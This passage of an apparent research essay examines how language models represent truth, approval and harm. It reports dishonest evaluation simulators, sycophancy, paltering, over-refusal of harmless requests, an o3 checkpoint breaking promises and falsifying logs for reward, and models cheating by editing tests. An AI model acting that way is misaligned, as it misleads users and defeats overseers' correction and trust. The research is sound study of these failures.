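Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. These diagrams are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. The simplest case has a fact Y, an evaluator's verdict E about Y, and the agent's answer D. The agent receives a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

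An answer D = y is *truthful* if Y = y. It is *honest* if y is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations), for every alternative ŷ

Here Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a record of 99 percent accuracy is honest when he repeats their call, even if the call is wrong. A referee who wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes and overrules their correct call is also honest. The definition concerns best guesses and ignores confidence, so a model that gives ibuprofen a 51 percent chance of being safe would count as honest if it said "safe", though a patient might disagree.

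If a referee earned a bonus for each correct decision and a perfect video review checked them all, he would do best to say what he thought most likely. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty while someone can check. Assistants also have to answer when nobody can check and no reward follows, and whether they are honest then depends on the goal they have already learned.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*. Friedl and his co-authors use this term when, on some training question, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Even frequent errors may not meet this condition. Suppose raters misjudge 40 percent of questions about drug interactions, and nothing in a question shows whether they will misjudge it. The most likely verdict is still the true one, so an agent gives up no expected reward by answering honestly. If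 they misjudge 60 percent, the most likely verdict is the false one, and an agent that maximizes expected reward will give the false answer every time.

According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every *robustly capable* agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent is one that always gives the answers with the highest expected reward, even when circumstances change. The proof is that such an agent gives the verdict it expects from the evaluator but believes the truth, because an earlier result by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent this capable must have an accurate causal model of its environment. So when the evaluator is wrong, the agent says something it doesn't believe.

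Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them right, and is then given code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. A model that aims to say what is true and a model that aims to match the engineer would give the same answers throughout training but different answers afterwards. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that matches the engineer. This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

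### How much the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If developers grant that a strategy is indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, it follows almost immediately that they cannot be certain of getting the honest agent. The substantive step in the proof is showing that an evaluation simulator earns full reward in training. The theorem gives no probability, so simulators could appear in nearly every training run or in one in a million.

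The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That doesn't follow from the theorem. A training procedure that isn't indifferent could respond only to behaviour and still reliably produce an honest agent, because of where it starts or how it searches.

The assumption of shared variables matters more for a study of concepts. Friedl and his co-authors assume that the agent represents the world using the world's own variables, so that a question about lithium levels refers to something the agent represents. Christiano and his co-authors treat a possible mismatch as a central difficulty. A model might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or use categories that people would not recognise. If an assistant had only a blend of accuracy, confidence and good organisation where people have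 a concept of truth, a direct translator would have no such concept to translate. The assistant's answer could not be honest or dishonest by the paper's definition, which requires a belief about the variable in question.

Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer not influence the evaluator's verdict, which is unrealistic for raters who read an argument before deciding. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training made wrong answers more convincing to readers. A model that can change a rater's mind can do more than predict what she would have thought unaided. The proof also relies on a result that requires the agent's observations to establish the truth with certainty, a condition that the theorem's statement omits. The theorem would probably still hold if the observations only made one answer much more likely than the others.

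The theorem describes what a model learns if training succeeds completely. No actual model is robustly capable in the paper's sense, since none gives the best-rewarded answer in all circumstances. An imperfect model trained on the 10,000 items might never learn the raters' rule and might follow the facts by default.

### Whether learning favours honest answers

Many machine-learning researchers would reply that, among the models that fit the data, training tends to find some much more readily than others. A model that answers from its own information seems simpler than one that works out somebody else's opinion.

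Whether imitating human answers is simpler than answering honestly depends on what the model already contains. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, compares two models that represent the world in the same way and reach the same conclusions about it. The honest model translates the question into its internal language and translates its conclusion back into English. The mimic finds its conclusion about what a person would reply and outputs that reply. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without interpreting the words. Christiano had illustrated the difference with invented figures of 10,000 bits to specify the honest translation and 1,000 to specify the mimic's method. With those figures, a learning method that favours short descriptions would start with a 9,000-bit bias towards the mimic, before any training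 on labels.

The honest model may be able to overcome this disadvantage. A good model of the world includes people who speak English, so it could supply most of what the translation needs. This is very plausible, according to the post, but it would fail in two cases. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, it contains no explicit mapping between words and meanings for the translation to use. If it represents how people reason, including their biases, the simplest way to reuse that representation also copies the biases, which turns the honest model into a mimic. The post then describes several flaws in a learning rule that Christiano had proposed to cancel the mimic's advantage.

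Christiano and colleagues conclude that a penalty on complexity could favour honesty in a small system and simulation in a large one. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes. A direct translator has to connect human concepts with the predictor's, and that may get more complicated as the predictor grows. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to reason from scratch about the video. This would help only if the training questions were hard enough that the simulator's reasoning took a lot of computation.

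To support this reply, researchers would have to train many models from different random starting points on entirely correct labels, then test them on items that the raters would have misjudged. If almost all the models followed the facts, the possibility described in Theorem 5.2 would be remote for models of that kind. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since the trend could reverse. They would also need to include some learnable errors in the labels in one version, to see how well the tendency to follow the facts holds up.

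### Concepts that pretraining may supply

A model may already have a concept of truth by the end of pretraining, in which case feedback may only have to select it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a general idea of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text well, a model has to represent the people who wrote it and the characters in it, so it learns to simulate many different ones. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

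This explains some otherwise strange results. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. There is also evidence from inside models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An autoencoder fitted to a pretrained model usually still works after post-training, which suggests that many of the model's concepts survive.

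In the lithium case, the choice between translator and simulator becomes a choice between characters, such as a candid pharmacist and someone who tells people what they already think. Text written by people contains both. Both would give correct answers to a rater who knew the correct answers, so perfect labels would still not decide between them. Selection does change the starting odds. Candid experts may be much more common in the training text than people who guess at an examiner's opinion, which would give feedback a favourable starting point.

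Systematic errors could have wider effects on this account than on a purely statistical one. Marks and colleagues describe how training on incorrect medical answers can make a malicious or sarcastic Assistant more probable, after which the model behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. Five hundred confident mistakes about drugs might have some of this effect, although a well-meaning person with false beliefs would be just as likely to make them.

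Selecting an honest character is not enough to make a direct translator, because the character's beliefs also have to match what the model represents as true. In one experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states. The proposed explanation is that the training made a nineteenth-century Assistant more probable. Such a character is sincere, but his beliefs are not the best information the model has. Similarly, an Assistant with the medical beliefs of a well-meaning lay rater would sincerely tell the woman with the sore back that ibuprofen is fine.

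Marks and his co-authors are unsure how completely their account explains an assistant's behaviour. They note that some representations first appear in post-training, and that those inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, so current methods would overstate the continuity between the two stages. Their evidence is about characters and traits such as sycophancy, so applying it to a concept of truth requires a further inference.

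The extension would need three findings about the same model. Before post-training, the model would have to contain a state that tracks the facts and not merely common belief, which is a hard distinction to make with truth probes. That state would have to remain after post-training. The assistant's answers would also have to depend on it, including on questions where its raters were wrong. Researchers could use the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 to check when such a state appears and whether a separate state for raters' approval develops later.

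### Looking inside the model

Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a strategy that could distinguish a translator from a simulator by how each one works, because that strategy would not be indifferent between them. Friedl et al. suggest studying models' internals to provide feedback. Christiano et al. had already reached a similar view and examined several ways to do this.

One of these methods uses the order of the predictor's calculations. A human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late stages. The method fails if a thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond permanently, then steals the real one later only if he is sure of escaping notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged,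 it can tell what people will believe but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter under pressure to answer early would score well by saying at that point that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One winning strategy is to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. A translator would report much the same thing about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator would switch abruptly from "gone" to "safe". But the predictor might store its information in something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the state but describes a very different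 world. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail on an actual language model. The Alignment Research Center wanted methods that would work however capable the systems became, so it looked for any case where a proposal might fail. Researchers studying current models can accept a lower standard, as long as they test the method on the kind of model they plan to use it on.

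*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) takes a more direct approach, using probes to find patterns of activation that point to the truth even when the model's output is false. But researchers usually train probes on labelled examples too. On the 9,500 well-judged items, a probe that reads the truth and one that reads what raters would say score exactly the same, so the scores can't distinguish them, just as with the two reporters.

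To tell whether a probe of a model's internals has found fact or judgement, researchers need crossed datasets, in which the two sometimes differ. They also need evidence that what the probe detects affects the model's answers. Even then, they can check whether it detects fact or judgement only on questions where somebody eventually learned the truth. To rely on the probe elsewhere, they would need a reason to expect that it detects the same thing on questions that nobody can answer.

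## Approval as an opinion, as a score and as something deserved

A rater who calls answer A true may be wrong, because the effect of ibuprofen on lithium doesn't depend on what she thinks. But she can hardly be wrong that she approves of it, because the underlying fact is her own judgement. Errors about approval can enter the training chain only later, when her judgement is recorded incorrectly, for example because she clicks on the wrong answer, or when a reward model extends it wrongly to new answers. A model that predicted every rater perfectly would make no mistakes about approval, but it would repeat all their mistakes about medicine if it treated their approval as truth.

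This holds only when "approved" describes an attitude that somebody has. People also speak of what someone should have approved, and in that sense the rater can again be wrong. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Developers who collect ratings hope that raters approve of answers because the answers are good, but in training an answer counts as good because a rater approved of it.

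### Four answers about a sore back

An "approved" answer could be one that a particular rater likes (*individual approval*), that raters in general would like (*general approval*), that the reward model scores highly (*the score*), or that a fully informed rater would approve (*deserved approval*).

To see how all four can differ, suppose the assistant drafts two more answers for the woman who takes lithium. Answer C recommends heat and gentle stretching instead of tablets and never mentions lithium. Answer D repeats the false claim in answer A at three times the length, with headings and a summary. Our rater once had a stomach ulcer, so she likes C best. Most other raters prefer A. The reward model scores D highest, because longer, more structured answers usually won in its training data, which contained few answers as long as D. A rater who knew the pharmacology and the woman's medical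 history would choose B, the hesitant answer that refers her to a pharmacist. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Answer | Our rater's ranking | Raters out of 100 who like it best | Reward model's score | Fully informed rater's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, confident, wrong about lithium | 2 | 52 | 2.1 | 3 |
| B: hesitant, right about lithium | 3 | 18 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C: heat and stretching, no mention of lithium | 1 | 14 | 0.7 | 2 |
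| D: the same claim as A, three times as long | 4 | 16 | 2.6 | 4 |

A reward model can be wrong about people's opinions. Its scores for D and A imply that σ(2.6 − 2.1), or 62 percent, of raters would prefer D to A. If only 25 of the hundred raters said they preferred D, the reward model would have been wrong about general approval. An assistant whose concept of approval was grounded in the score would still be right to class D as the most approved answer.

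Deserved approval is the hardest to define. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements as claims about how an impartial observer who knew all the facts would react. A similar analysis works well for the lithium example, where informed raters would agree, so there may be a fact about which medical answer deserves approval. It works less well for tone, where there may be no such fact, since two people who knew everything about a grieving user might still disagree about whether a reply should be brisk or gentle. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges a practical version of this problem, that no single default personality can suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

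The stored labels in the standard record don't identify the rater, so a reward model trained on them learns mostly what raters in general like. In use, however, an assistant talks to one person at a time, who often reveals what she thinks. *Sycophancy* occurs when the assistant lets her opinion decide a question it doesn't settle. For example, if she writes that she is fairly sure ibuprofen is safe with lithium, a sycophantic assistant agrees, gaining her approval for a false answer that doesn't deserve it.

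### Training on the score and training on correctness

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, R^train corresponds to the score, R^human corresponds to the approval of individual raters, and R* (correctness) comes closest to deserved approval. Training on the score raised raters' approval but barely changed correctness.

The reward models were trained on judgements from different people than the readers who gave this extra approval. One reward model learned from an earlier project's raters, who had worked without a time limit, and the other from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. So whatever the assistant learned from one group's preferences also won approval from another group.

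Wen and colleagues found that the retrained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and kept its arguments for wrong answers consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The retrained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students who judged them relied on tests they wrote themselves. In one case its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full list of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but was easier to recognize as wrong. The students' error rate rose from 31 to 46 percent even though they spent slightly longer on each program.

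For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on R* and had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers increased much less than it had after training on the score. The misleading answers therefore seem to have come from flaws in the score rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

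The same comparison shows where correctness and deserved approval differ. On the reading task, R* rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer, regardless of the argument it gave. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many readers marked themselves as unsure. A fully informed rater would presumably also want a good explanation. On the programming task, where the program is the whole answer, the students became more confident and better calibrated.

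These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and were built on base models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current assistants. The results also don't show that the models had any concept of approval. A model that had learned to write consistent arguments and code that handles simple inputs would have received the same approval without representing raters.

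### Claims that no longer follow the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly whether training for approval weakens the link between the information a model has and the statements it produces. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for whether it is true.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, an assistant helped a customer in an imaginary online shop. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't show either way. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind, and another language model classified what the assistant claimed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed that the product had the feature,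 before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To summarise the change, Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories. With three possible facts and three possible claims (has it, lacks it, uncertain), the formula is

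V = √( χ² / 2N )

where N is the number of cases and χ² grows as the counts depart from what they would be if claims had nothing to do with facts. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when each fact always goes with its own claim. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

After training, the model still described the feature as missing in 25.8 percent of the cases where it was missing, compared with 1.2 percent of the cases where the product had it. The paper's phrase "largely indifferent" to the truth is therefore a little strong. The model had become heavily biased towards good news, but its statements were still somewhat associated with the truth.

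To test whether the model had lost track of which products had the feature or had stopped reporting what it knew, the researchers asked it separately, in a multiple-choice question, and took the probability it gave each option as an estimate of its belief. They calculated a *Bullshit Index*, which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these estimated beliefs and the model's claims. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They concluded that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

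If that is right, training for approval can leave a model's concept of truth largely intact while changing how the model uses it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the multiple-choice answers are also outputs and the same training could have changed them. A stronger test would compare the model's claims with the results of a probe of its activations, if there were good reason to think the probe tracked the facts.

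In the shop, the customer's approval at the time can also differ from the approval she might give after unpacking the product. RLHF raised her satisfaction, with more than 80 percent of responses receiving the top rating, but it also made *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, more harmful. The estimated loss to the customer when a response contained paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well her purchase served her.

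### An update that users liked

Something similar happened in a public product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

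Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up records one user's opinion of one answer, usually given moments after reading it. The new signal made these opinions part of the score. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

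Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, although none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Individual approval, general approval and the score therefore all favoured the update, at least over a few days and among the people who tried it. The objection was based on a standard that none of them measured, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly went against the Spec. The expert testers' doubts were closer to the company's later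 view than the users' ratings were, although the testers were far from fully informed raters, since they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style.

The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI gave only an early assessment, without figures for what each change contributed. OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. This fits the idea that the model was following individual users' approval, since memory would give it more information about what a particular user thinks. But a general habit of warmth and agreement could also explain much of the behaviour.

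In its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would catch advice that turns out badly within a few weeks, but it would do less about a pleasant falsehood that users never discover, because long-term satisfaction is still their opinion.

### Agreement inside the model

Recent studies of models' internals suggest that sycophancy comes from more than one internal state. If it came only from a state meaning "this person will approve", interfering with that state should affect every kind of sycophancy.

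Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement in several models. They found a separate direction in the activations for each, and steering along one direction could strengthen or weaken that behaviour without affecting the others. The separation between the two kinds of agreement matters most here, because the assistant may use much the same words when a user is right and when it goes along with a mistake. If the activations differ consistently between the two cases, the model probably carries some information about whether the user is right, even when it agrees with a mistake.

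Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, examined how a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer. They traced the effect to certain *attention heads*, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The opinion reaches the last position in the prompt early in the model's processing and then biases which answer the model retrieves. Disabling these heads reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. When the user gave no opinion and just asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer in favour of a revised one.

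*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also studies sycophancy in this second sense, where a user's objection makes the model abandon a correct answer. Steering again worked best on a subset of attention heads, which attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's reply to it.

The models remain accurate when researchers disable the heads, which suggests that their information about the facts is stored separately from the effect of the user's opinion. However, these experiments concern a user whose opinion is visible in the conversation. They don't show whether a model also represents the raters or the reward model that shaped it, since neither appears in the prompt.

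### Whatever the scorer rewards

A model that has learned to get high scores could have learned many separate habits or one general rule. Researchers can distinguish these by changing what the model is taught about the scorer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents describing the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and tested whether it also exploited others.

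As an invented example, suppose the documents say that reward models favour answers containing proverbs, metric units or rhymes. Training rewards proverbs and metric units but never rhymes. A model that had learned only those two habits would have no reason to start rhyming. If it rhymes anyway, the simplest explanation is that it learned to do whatever reward models favour, and knew from the documents that they favour rhymes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise the actual result in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*: after learning what reward models prefer, the models generalised to behave accordingly.

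But the documents alone might have produced the behaviour. A model that reads thousands of pages about rhyming answers may become more likely to rhyme, or it may infer that users like rhymes and try to please them. Researchers could check this by comparing four versions of the model: one with the documents, one with the training, one with both and one with neither. If the model with only the documents rhymed as often as the model with both, researchers would not need to suppose that the training had taught it a general rule about scorers.

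Højmark and colleagues ran into the problem of inferred preferences in practice. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it invented documents in which EU law required a certain style of code. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law. Their solution was to put two parties in conflict. One copy of a model read documents in which an automatic grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

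gap = rate of comprehensions (grader likes them, users don't) − rate of comprehensions (users like them, grader doesn't)

Scores range from 100 percentage points, for a model that always follows the grader, to −100, for one that always follows the users. Both copies read about both styles in equal amounts, and the documents never described an AI adopting either, so mere exposure to a style can't easily produce a gap.

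The same documents affected some models much more than others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The documents were identical, so they can't explain these increases by themselves. The training in cheating had made the models' coding style depend more on what they believed a grader wanted, even though the documents didn't mention the tricks they had learned.

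Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it read instead that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. The late version's rate without either statement was close to 87 percent, so most of its 78-point gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

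Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the trend, including that a late version might absorb documents better than an early one, and none accounted for it well. They also point out that in the tests of coding style, conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership, produced much less change over the same period. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also has a weakness, since a model deliberately trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test settings, perhaps because that training hadn't fully worked.

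The grader in these documents corresponds to the score, one of the four meanings of approval, and the late version followed the grader even against the wishes of users and developers. The score had not necessarily replaced the model's other concepts. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out. It applied the concept of honesty correctly but acted on its belief about the reward.

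OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 reasoned more and more about rewards and oversight during the same reinforcement learning, including in tasks where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. In its written reasoning, the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, and increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it. It may therefore have a single concept of the scorer that covers human reviewers, test programs and reward models. If so, asking whether that concept is grounded in opinions or in the score may impose a distinction that the model doesn't make.

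Models sometimes think about a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on two of its models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The steering result is more informative because it suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

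Later training can make the written evidence harder to interpret. In a test where o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, reasoning about oversight appeared in 54.9 percent of samples at the end of this reinforcement learning and in 2.7 percent at release. Falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty and stopped writing about graders. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. It would help to give the released model documents in which the grader rewards falsified logs, since only a model still following the grader should start falsifying them again.

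## Harm as consequence, as judgement and as written rule

Harm is more like truth than like approval, because a rater can easily be wrong about whether following an answer would damage someone's kidneys. But people who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about whether a cruel joke is harmful, and examining the joke's target may not settle it. Training complicates the concept further because developers teach assistants to refuse harmful requests, so in much of the training data the harmful requests are also the refused ones.

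### Four things "harmful" could be about

A model that classes a request as harmful could be responding to the injury that answering it would probably cause (*likely injury*) or to how raters would judge the request (*raters' judgement*). It could also be responding to a category in the developer's written rules (*the policy category*) or to the refusals that follow similar requests in the training data (*the refusal label*).

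Likely injury needs a more exact definition, because a question by itself injures nobody. What matters is the difference that an answer makes:

likely injury of request q = E(injury | the assistant answers q) − E(injury | it does not answer q)

E stands for the expected amount, averaged over the people who might send the request and what they might do next. A request for facts printed on every medicine packet would score low even if a few of the people asking meant to cause harm.

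The question "How do I kill the lights in my room?" is harmless, and no sensible rater or policy would object to it. But a model could learn to refuse it if the training data contained hundreds of refusals to requests with the word "kill" and few answers to them. "How much honey should I stir into my six-month-old's porridge?" sounds like any other cooking question, but honey can give babies under a year old botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning. An assistant that simply named a quantity would put the child at risk. In a third case, a company's policy forbids jokes about people's appearance, and a user asks for a rude joke about his own bald head. The table assumes lay raters who have never heard of infant botulism.

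| Request | Likely injury | Raters' judgement | Policy category | Refusal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the lights | None | Harmless | None | Refused |
| Honey for a baby | Serious | Harmless | None | Answered |
| Joke about the user's own baldness | Little or none | Divided | Forbidden | Refused |

Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading in financial markets, and declined to help a user who wanted to "sever" his employment. Both questions come from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words in them.

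### Whether there is a fact to be right about

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm, in the sense that matters for law, as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs that person. A man who loses a job to a better candidate is worse off, but by this definition the candidate has not harmed him. Whether an event set back someone's interests is largely an empirical question, but which interests count and whether the setback was a wrong are partly questions of value.

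A *realist* about harm holds that some things are bad for people whatever anyone thinks of them. In the first half of the twentieth century, shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit, and customers and staff saw no danger in it. The radiation was hazardous, so a realist can say they were mistaken. But a realist also has to say how bad humiliation or lost privacy is compared with a damaged kidney, and no one is an expert on that question in the way a pharmacologist is an expert on drugs.

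On a *rater-relative* view, calling something harmful reports or expresses how people judge it. This view is most convincing for insults, which hurt largely because of how people take them. It also allows for differences between communities. Its defenders have to say whose judgement counts, and they have trouble explaining how the shoe shops did harm when nobody objected.

A *rule-based* view treats "harmful" like "offside" in football. The rules create the category, so a referee can misapply it, but it makes no sense to say that everyone has always been wrong about what offside is. Defining harm by rules lets a developer train raters, check their work and tell users in advance what to expect. But the view has difficulty explaining why people can sensibly ask whether a policy forbids the right things. A defender could reply that "harmful" in a developer's policy is a technical term, as "assault"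 is in law, and that critics of the policy are using the word in its ordinary sense.

The choice between these views affects what a dataset's labels mean. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, distinguishes *prescriptive* guidelines, under which every rater applies one interpretation, from *descriptive* ones, which are meant to record the variety of opinion. A single correct label suits prescriptive guidelines but defeats the purpose of descriptive ones. Most of the datasets reduce several ratings to one label. Forty-eight use a simple majority, 27 bring in extra raters, and nine drop the items on which raters disagreed. A model trained on these datasets can't learn from a label alone whether raters disagreed about an item.

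The realist view of harm is hard to reject for botulism, while the rater-relative view is more plausible for insults. A model's concept of harm could be mixed in the same way, or it could have a single basis that fits one of these cases badly.

### Raters who disagree in a pattern

Part of the disagreement about harm follows raters' beliefs and backgrounds, so the choice of raters can change what a model learns.

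*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, asked politically and demographically varied participants to rate the toxicity of social-media posts. Some posts contained anti-Black language, some were in African American English, and some contained vulgar words. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic. The researchers also found that a popular automatic toxicity detector's scores reflected only some of these beliefs, so such a detector can reproduce the outlook of particular raters.

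Aroyo et al. (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, found that perceptions of safety in chatbot conversations varied with raters' region, ethnic group, age and gender. They gathered more than 2.5 million ratings from people in two countries, with 70 to 123 raters for each item. In one part of the dataset, according to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations. They answered whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and false claims, so two people could both answer "yes" with quite different harms in mind.

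Raters' demographic backgrounds explain less of this disagreement than one might expect. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement score of only 0.24 on the DICES safety data, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the raters' demographic groups were only weakly related to their ratings.

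For the *PluriHarms* dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100, according to their own values. A language model had written requests ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and the researchers deliberately picked many borderline ones. Features of the request, such as whether it involved self-harm or crime, explained about 27 percent of the variance in ratings. The rater's traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who often used social media or had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

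These figures give some support to both the realist and the rater-relative view. The raters were responding to something in the requests, and they gave more weight to immediate physical danger than to psychological or social harm. But the requests' features and the raters' traits together left much of the variation unexplained. The share due to traits also depends on which requests were chosen. If the set had included more extreme cases, the raters would probably have agreed more.

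A realist can also treat raters' judgements as evidence of harm, and treat some raters as better placed to recognise it than others. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares labels from members of the group that a message targets with labels from outsiders. It uses *missed harm* for cases where only members see harm, and *amplified harm* for cases where only outsiders do. Outsiders more often missed harm in messages about Asian people and more often amplified it in messages about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. The two terms make sense only if members' judgement is the standard, or at least the better evidence. Someone who weighted all raters' opinions equally would describe the same data as disagreement.

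### One direction for refusal

Researchers who look for harm inside a model usually start from refusal, because refusals are easy to count. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged a model's activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then took the difference:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful requests) − mean activation (harmless requests)

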